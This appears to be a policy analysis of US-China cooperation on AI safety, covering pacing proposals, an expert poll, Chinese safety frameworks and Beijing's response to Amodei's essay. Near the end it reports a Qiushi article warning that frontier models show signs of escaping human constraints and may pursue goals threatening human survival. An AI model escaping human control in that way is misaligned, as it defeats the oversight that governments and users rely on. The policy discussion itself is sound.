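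Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, suggests that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could write such requirements into its own law, so they would go less far than pacing and wouldn't necessarily need a binding agreement.

Other advocates want a formal pact. Kimmel describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the US and China contain the risks of frontier AI through a deal modeled on arms control. They would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel calls such scenarios "wide-eyed". China may see them as a covert way to contain its rise, and it is reluctant to accept the openness and restraint that arms control requires. He thinks China's approach to nuclear weapons is a better comparison. China appears to be building toward parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. If he is right, Beijing might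 become more willing to negotiate as its models catch up, but the technology would become more dangerous in the meantime.

Prescott (2026), who also writes for Carnegie, is harsher about the consequences of waiting. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* warns that people may remember the September summit as a "fatal blunder" in which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action.

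### What veterans of such talks expect

Kimmel's poll is a rough check on these proposals. It covered seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump and Biden, and six people from Track II or AI safety work. Both groups rated each of the twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that an official dialogue would lead to meaningful progress, and again for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. The former officials were less hopeful about official talks than the other group.

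The two groups disagreed mainly about feasibility. Both thought that cooperation would be valuable, though the Track II group considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the risk that AI models help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors, such as terrorists
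- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align on them. They are more like the safety test in the example than the delay, since each government has its own reasons to keep such weapons from terrorists. But the poll didn't include a panel of Chinese officials, so it can't show that Beijing sees its interests the same way.

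### The case against talking

Some American critics, whom Kimmel summarizes without naming, doubt that even modest talks are worthwhile. They argue that China has an incentive to give up very little and that long negotiations delay changes it would like to prevent. Either government may want talks only to look responsible or to have something to announce. The two governments also use words such as "secure" and "controllable" differently, so a shared statement may hide a disagreement. The critics add that China was slow to enforce earlier promises on hacking and trade.

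Kimmel considers these points fair but doesn't think they make cooperation on safety hopeless. They are stronger objections to a bargain than to Sheehan's exchanges of information, which require no concessions from either side. There is still a risk that American officials will delay new export controls to protect the talks, though they did not do so before the Shenzhen summit.

Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient", but he doesn't say what should replace it. If the danger called for a long joint delay, the two governments would probably need an agreement of the sort he now considers out of reach. They took more than a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons. Sheehan thinks starting with modest cooperation could lay a more solid foundation for later work than starting with unrealistically high goals.

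## What is Sheehan's evidence that China takes AI risk seriously?

AI safety in parallel can work only if Beijing has its own reasons to worry about AI. Sheehan has gathered evidence on this since at least 2024, from Chinese policy documents and conversations with people who influence them. He has a good case that Chinese scientists and policy advisers worry about AI, though often about different dangers than Americans want to discuss. He knows much less about what Xi and his colleagues think.

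### Scientists and the Third Plenum

In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) traced China's concern about AI risk to a few eminent computer scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major AI lab, co-wrote a paper about an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system keeps improving itself until it far surpasses human abilities. The paper warned that without countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan did not find the argument especially new, but he thought the paper mattered because Gao was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership.

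Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, went further in public. In October 2023 he and several foreign scientists warned that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In March 2024 Yao and the head of the Chinese startup Zhipu AI signed a statement in Beijing on limits AI developers should not exceed.

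Sheehan argued that such people have more political influence in China than they would in the United States, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies and business leaders are less able to shape the debate. But he also found that most Chinese research on frontier safety came from universities, and that the leading AI companies had published relatively little.

In July 2024 the concern seemed to reach the top of the Party. The Third Plenum, a gathering of Party leaders that sets economic and social policy about every five years, called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The leaders didn't say which dangers they meant, so Sheehan looked at where they put the clause. It comes in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biological hazards, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content. He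 concluded that the leaders had in mind large threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

This inference is reasonable but not strong. The clause comes directly after a call to strengthen cybersecurity, so it may refer only to protecting AI systems from hackers. Official commentaries didn't clarify its meaning. One discussed jobs, privacy and international relations without explicitly mentioning frontier risks, while a later op-ed in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology".

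The Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), adds to the difficulty because it also means security. Sheehan told Colville (2024) in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* that the Party had mostly used *anquan* in AI to mean political stability and control of content. Over the previous year, he had seen officials begin to use the word for catastrophic risks, alongside terms they had once used for large industrial accidents. In this newer sense, a company's failure to label a deepfake is a compliance problem with the internet regulator, not an AI safety problem. Both senses remain in use, so an American and a Chinese official could sincerely agree to cooperate on AI *anquan* when one means rogue models and the other means online rumors.

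### The two safety frameworks

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a guide to AI risks and countermeasures from two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration, and it gave Sheehan something more detailed to work with. He told ChinaTalk that the first version, from 2024, was "super high level" and had very little on what Americans call AI safety. The second came out in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe several large changes:

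- The drafters warn that AI could give extremists and terrorists knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and propose keeping such data out of training.
- They want humans to keep the final say over AI systems, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.
- They discuss the risks of open-source models, which criminals could retrain for malicious purposes. Sheehan and Singer find the proposed remedy, stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from these models, unsatisfying.
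- They say plainly that AI will sharply reduce demand for traditional labor, where the first version had a vague reference to changing views on employment.

This evidence is stronger if the drafters wrote the framework for Chinese readers, because a document for foreigners might be mere diplomacy. The signs are mixed. The framework came with an official English translation, and its drafters say they wrote the first version to promote consensus among governments. But Chinese standards bodies had already begun turning that version into technical standards. The Cyberspace Administration also released the second version at a domestic cybersecurity event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for domestic use, which seems right.

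The framework is not binding, however, and it lists nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer don't know how the Party ranks them. China had so far written its binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and they judged that Beijing still gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

Sheehan based his remark that Beijing hadn't made up its mind about AI safety partly on conversations with some of the people involved. He told ChinaTalk that when he asked them in September 2025 what the new passages meant, they said Beijing was still undecided. This is among his most believable evidence, since people trying to impress a foreign researcher would probably have claimed more.

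By early 2026 China had also created a working group on technical standards for AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab. Zhou had argued in 2024 that AI research urgently needed to shift toward safety. Sheehan wrote the same year that new institutions for frontier safety would be a sign of serious intent. A standards group is a modest example of such an institution, though Chinese regulators often turn standards into requirements.

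Sheehan sees a three-stage pattern in how Beijing treats a new technology. Beijing first controls political speech, then spreads the technology through the economy, and only then deals with the wider effects. He thinks AI is entering the third stage, which began in earnest with rules on human-like chatbots in April 2026.

Even so, concern about safety may not keep rising. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Beijing cycles between favoring control and favoring growth, depending on how strong it thinks its technology and economy are. After ChatGPT appeared, for example, the leadership shifted its priorities from control to catching up. Claude Mythos could have pushed Beijing in either direction, because it showed both that AI was more dangerous than many had assumed and that China was behind. In May 2026, Sheehan was hearing from some contacts that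 officials regarded Mythos as just another cybersecurity problem, and from others that officials were "pretty shook".

### What a dozen specialists worry about

Sheehan's small surveys are the closest thing he has to a measurement. He asked a dozen or so specialists to rank seven risks, including job losses, discrimination and catastrophic risk, by how much each worried them over the coming decade. In 2026, job losses rose from sixth place to second, virtually tied with misinformation for first.

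Sheehan acknowledges selection bias, but with so few people, the rise of jobs in the ranking could also be due to chance. If they had ranked the seven risks at random both times, jobs would still have had about a 12 percent chance (6/49) of rising at least four places, and there would have been about a 70 percent chance of at least one of the seven risks rising that much. The jump proves little by itself, but it is more convincing because jobs and misinformation finished far ahead of everything else in 2026, and because official documents shifted in the same direction. The second framework has a blunt passage on labor, and in January 2026 the labor ministry promised a policy response to AI's effect on employment.

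Sheehan gives no figure for catastrophic risk in either year. Since it was on the list, it must have finished well behind the top two in 2026, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that Beijing will want to discuss pathogens or rogue AI. Rankings are relative, though, so the participants could have become more worried about catastrophe while becoming even more worried about jobs. They also answered before Mythos, so their answers don't reflect any effect it had on their views.

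### Does Beijing fear terrorists with AI?

In May 2026 Sheehan gave ChinaTalk what he called a "half-baked take" on why Chinese experts had long been more skeptical about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Americans expect to be the first target of foreign terrorists. The Chinese government, he suggested, thinks of terrorists mainly as a domestic problem involving one ethnic group and worries less about foreign attackers.

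Gewirtz and the host, Jordan Schneider, called it a bad take. Schneider pointed to Xinjiang, where by some accounts Beijing hardened its policy partly out of fear of extremist ideas and terrorists coming from abroad. He added that people in China can hardly discuss terrorism in public, so outsiders may be mistaking silence for a lack of concern. Gewirtz said the Party under Xi plans for catastrophe more than any other regime he could think of. He attributed its relative calm to assumptions about how much AI adds to existing capabilities, and thought those assumptions might be changing.

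Sheehan clarified that he thinks the Party is paranoid, but mostly about the United States. He said fear of another state is fundamentally different from fear of a terrorist group.

Gewirtz suggested testing the explanations against Japan, which has suffered a sarin gas attack. If experience of terrorism drives concern about AI, the Japanese should be unusually worried about it. If they aren't, beliefs about what AI can do are probably more important. Nobody on the podcast knew how worried the Japanese are.

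The narrower version of Sheehan's idea is still plausible, but Chinese documents increasingly count against it. The 2025 framework specifically mentions terrorists. In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, described criminals using AI to attack water and electricity systems in several cities around the world, with the attacks traced to several countries. The dispute matters for official talks because Kimmel's respondents saw non-state actors as one of the more promising subjects, and Beijing would have less reason of its own to discuss them if Sheehan were right.

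### Amodei's essay and the idea of slowing down

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety might require pacing, as did Anthropic executives and the AI company employees in their open letter. Chinese media covered these statements, but the government made no official statement. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". China's Foreign Ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Some commentators concluded that China had rejected any cooperation on AI safety.

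In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) think those commentators misread the reaction. Amodei had argued that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allows, and he named the Chinese Communist Party as the main rival. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also asked Washington to act against chip smuggling and remote access to data centers outside China.

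State media therefore read the plan as an attempt to hold Chinese companies back and then use the lead to write the world's safety rules without China. Their editorials barely discussed whether slowing down was a good idea. Sheehan and Zhuang say this was to be expected, because when someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Party, the Party will respond to the attack.

The quiet summer supports them, since the earlier calls for pacing provoked no such anger. Amodei's essay was more prominent, which may explain part of the difference. But state media were also hostile to Americans who opposed a slowdown. In the *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who say that both American camps want to contain China. This fits the view that pacing itself was not the main offense, but it also suggests that Beijing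 might distrust a more polite proposal.

Sheehan and Zhuang distinguish between rejecting pacing, which means refusing it outright on geopolitical grounds, and being skeptical of it. Skeptics doubt the motives of the people proposing pacing, or doubt that it could work, and such doubts could in principle be answered. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. If most Chinese experts are skeptics, it is not yet settled that China won't slow down.

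Other accounts describe both kinds of doubt. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI widely. Liu expects AI to end his specialty, but he sees no point in holding back because other companies would build the same models anyway. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating.

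Sheehan and Zhuang stress that the Chinese technical and policy community is "in no way embracing pacing". Their most hopeful evidence is that some influential members have privately expressed interest in pacing as one response to frontier risks. Readers can't check this, and people willing to talk to an American researcher are probably friendlier to cooperation than their colleagues.

At least one prominent expert has since sounded more like a rejecter. On 2 December Gao Wen, who had warned of catastrophe in a 2021 paper, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", as Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. Gao said that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another", and that regulation should make systems trustworthy. His reason was development, not rivalry with America, so his position doesn't fit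 neatly into either category. It is also a reason for caution about Sheehan's 2024 evidence, because a scientist can believe that AI may be catastrophic and still oppose slowing down.

### What the top leaders think

When Colville asked Sheehan in 2024 what senior Party leaders understood about AI, he answered, "we don't really know". He could only infer it from whom they listened to. For example, Xi had sent Yao a personal letter of congratulation, which shows that Xi respects Yao but not that he agrees with him about AI. Sheehan also said that the leaders had become more directly involved in AI policy since 2023 because they had come to see AI as a matter of national power, so their attention is not in itself evidence that they are concerned about safety.

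Senior figures have said more since then, but not all of it supports the same conclusion. Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay on AI fears the day after Amodei's. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Chen put threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyber threats second. He did not mention human extinction.

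Two months later *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November.

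*Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also gives reasons for caution. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. The passage may express the journal's view without signaling a change of policy. The journal article also criticizes unilateral export controls, and its author doesn't call for slowing down. Still, an idea that Gao had put in a 2021 research paper had reached the Party's main journal five years later, much as Sheehan's account of scientists' influence would predict.

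Xi's own words are less specific. *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (Chen Zhimin, 2026), a *People's Daily* commentary on China's role in AI governance, quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi called for early-warning and emergency-response systems and said that AI must always remain under human control. He immediately added that countries should oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI, apparently referring to American restrictions. Xi may sincerely fear losing control of AI, but Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control, so a leader worried mainly about the Party could use the same words.

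None of these texts shows how much growth or military advantage the leaders would give up to reduce the danger. Sheehan has passed on one story, which he places "firmly in the realm of rumor", that Vice-Premier He Lifeng became personally worried about AI's effect on jobs and commissioned a study. If the story is true, He Lifeng, who met Bessent in New York in September, has his own reason to worry about AI, but an incident channel would not address it.
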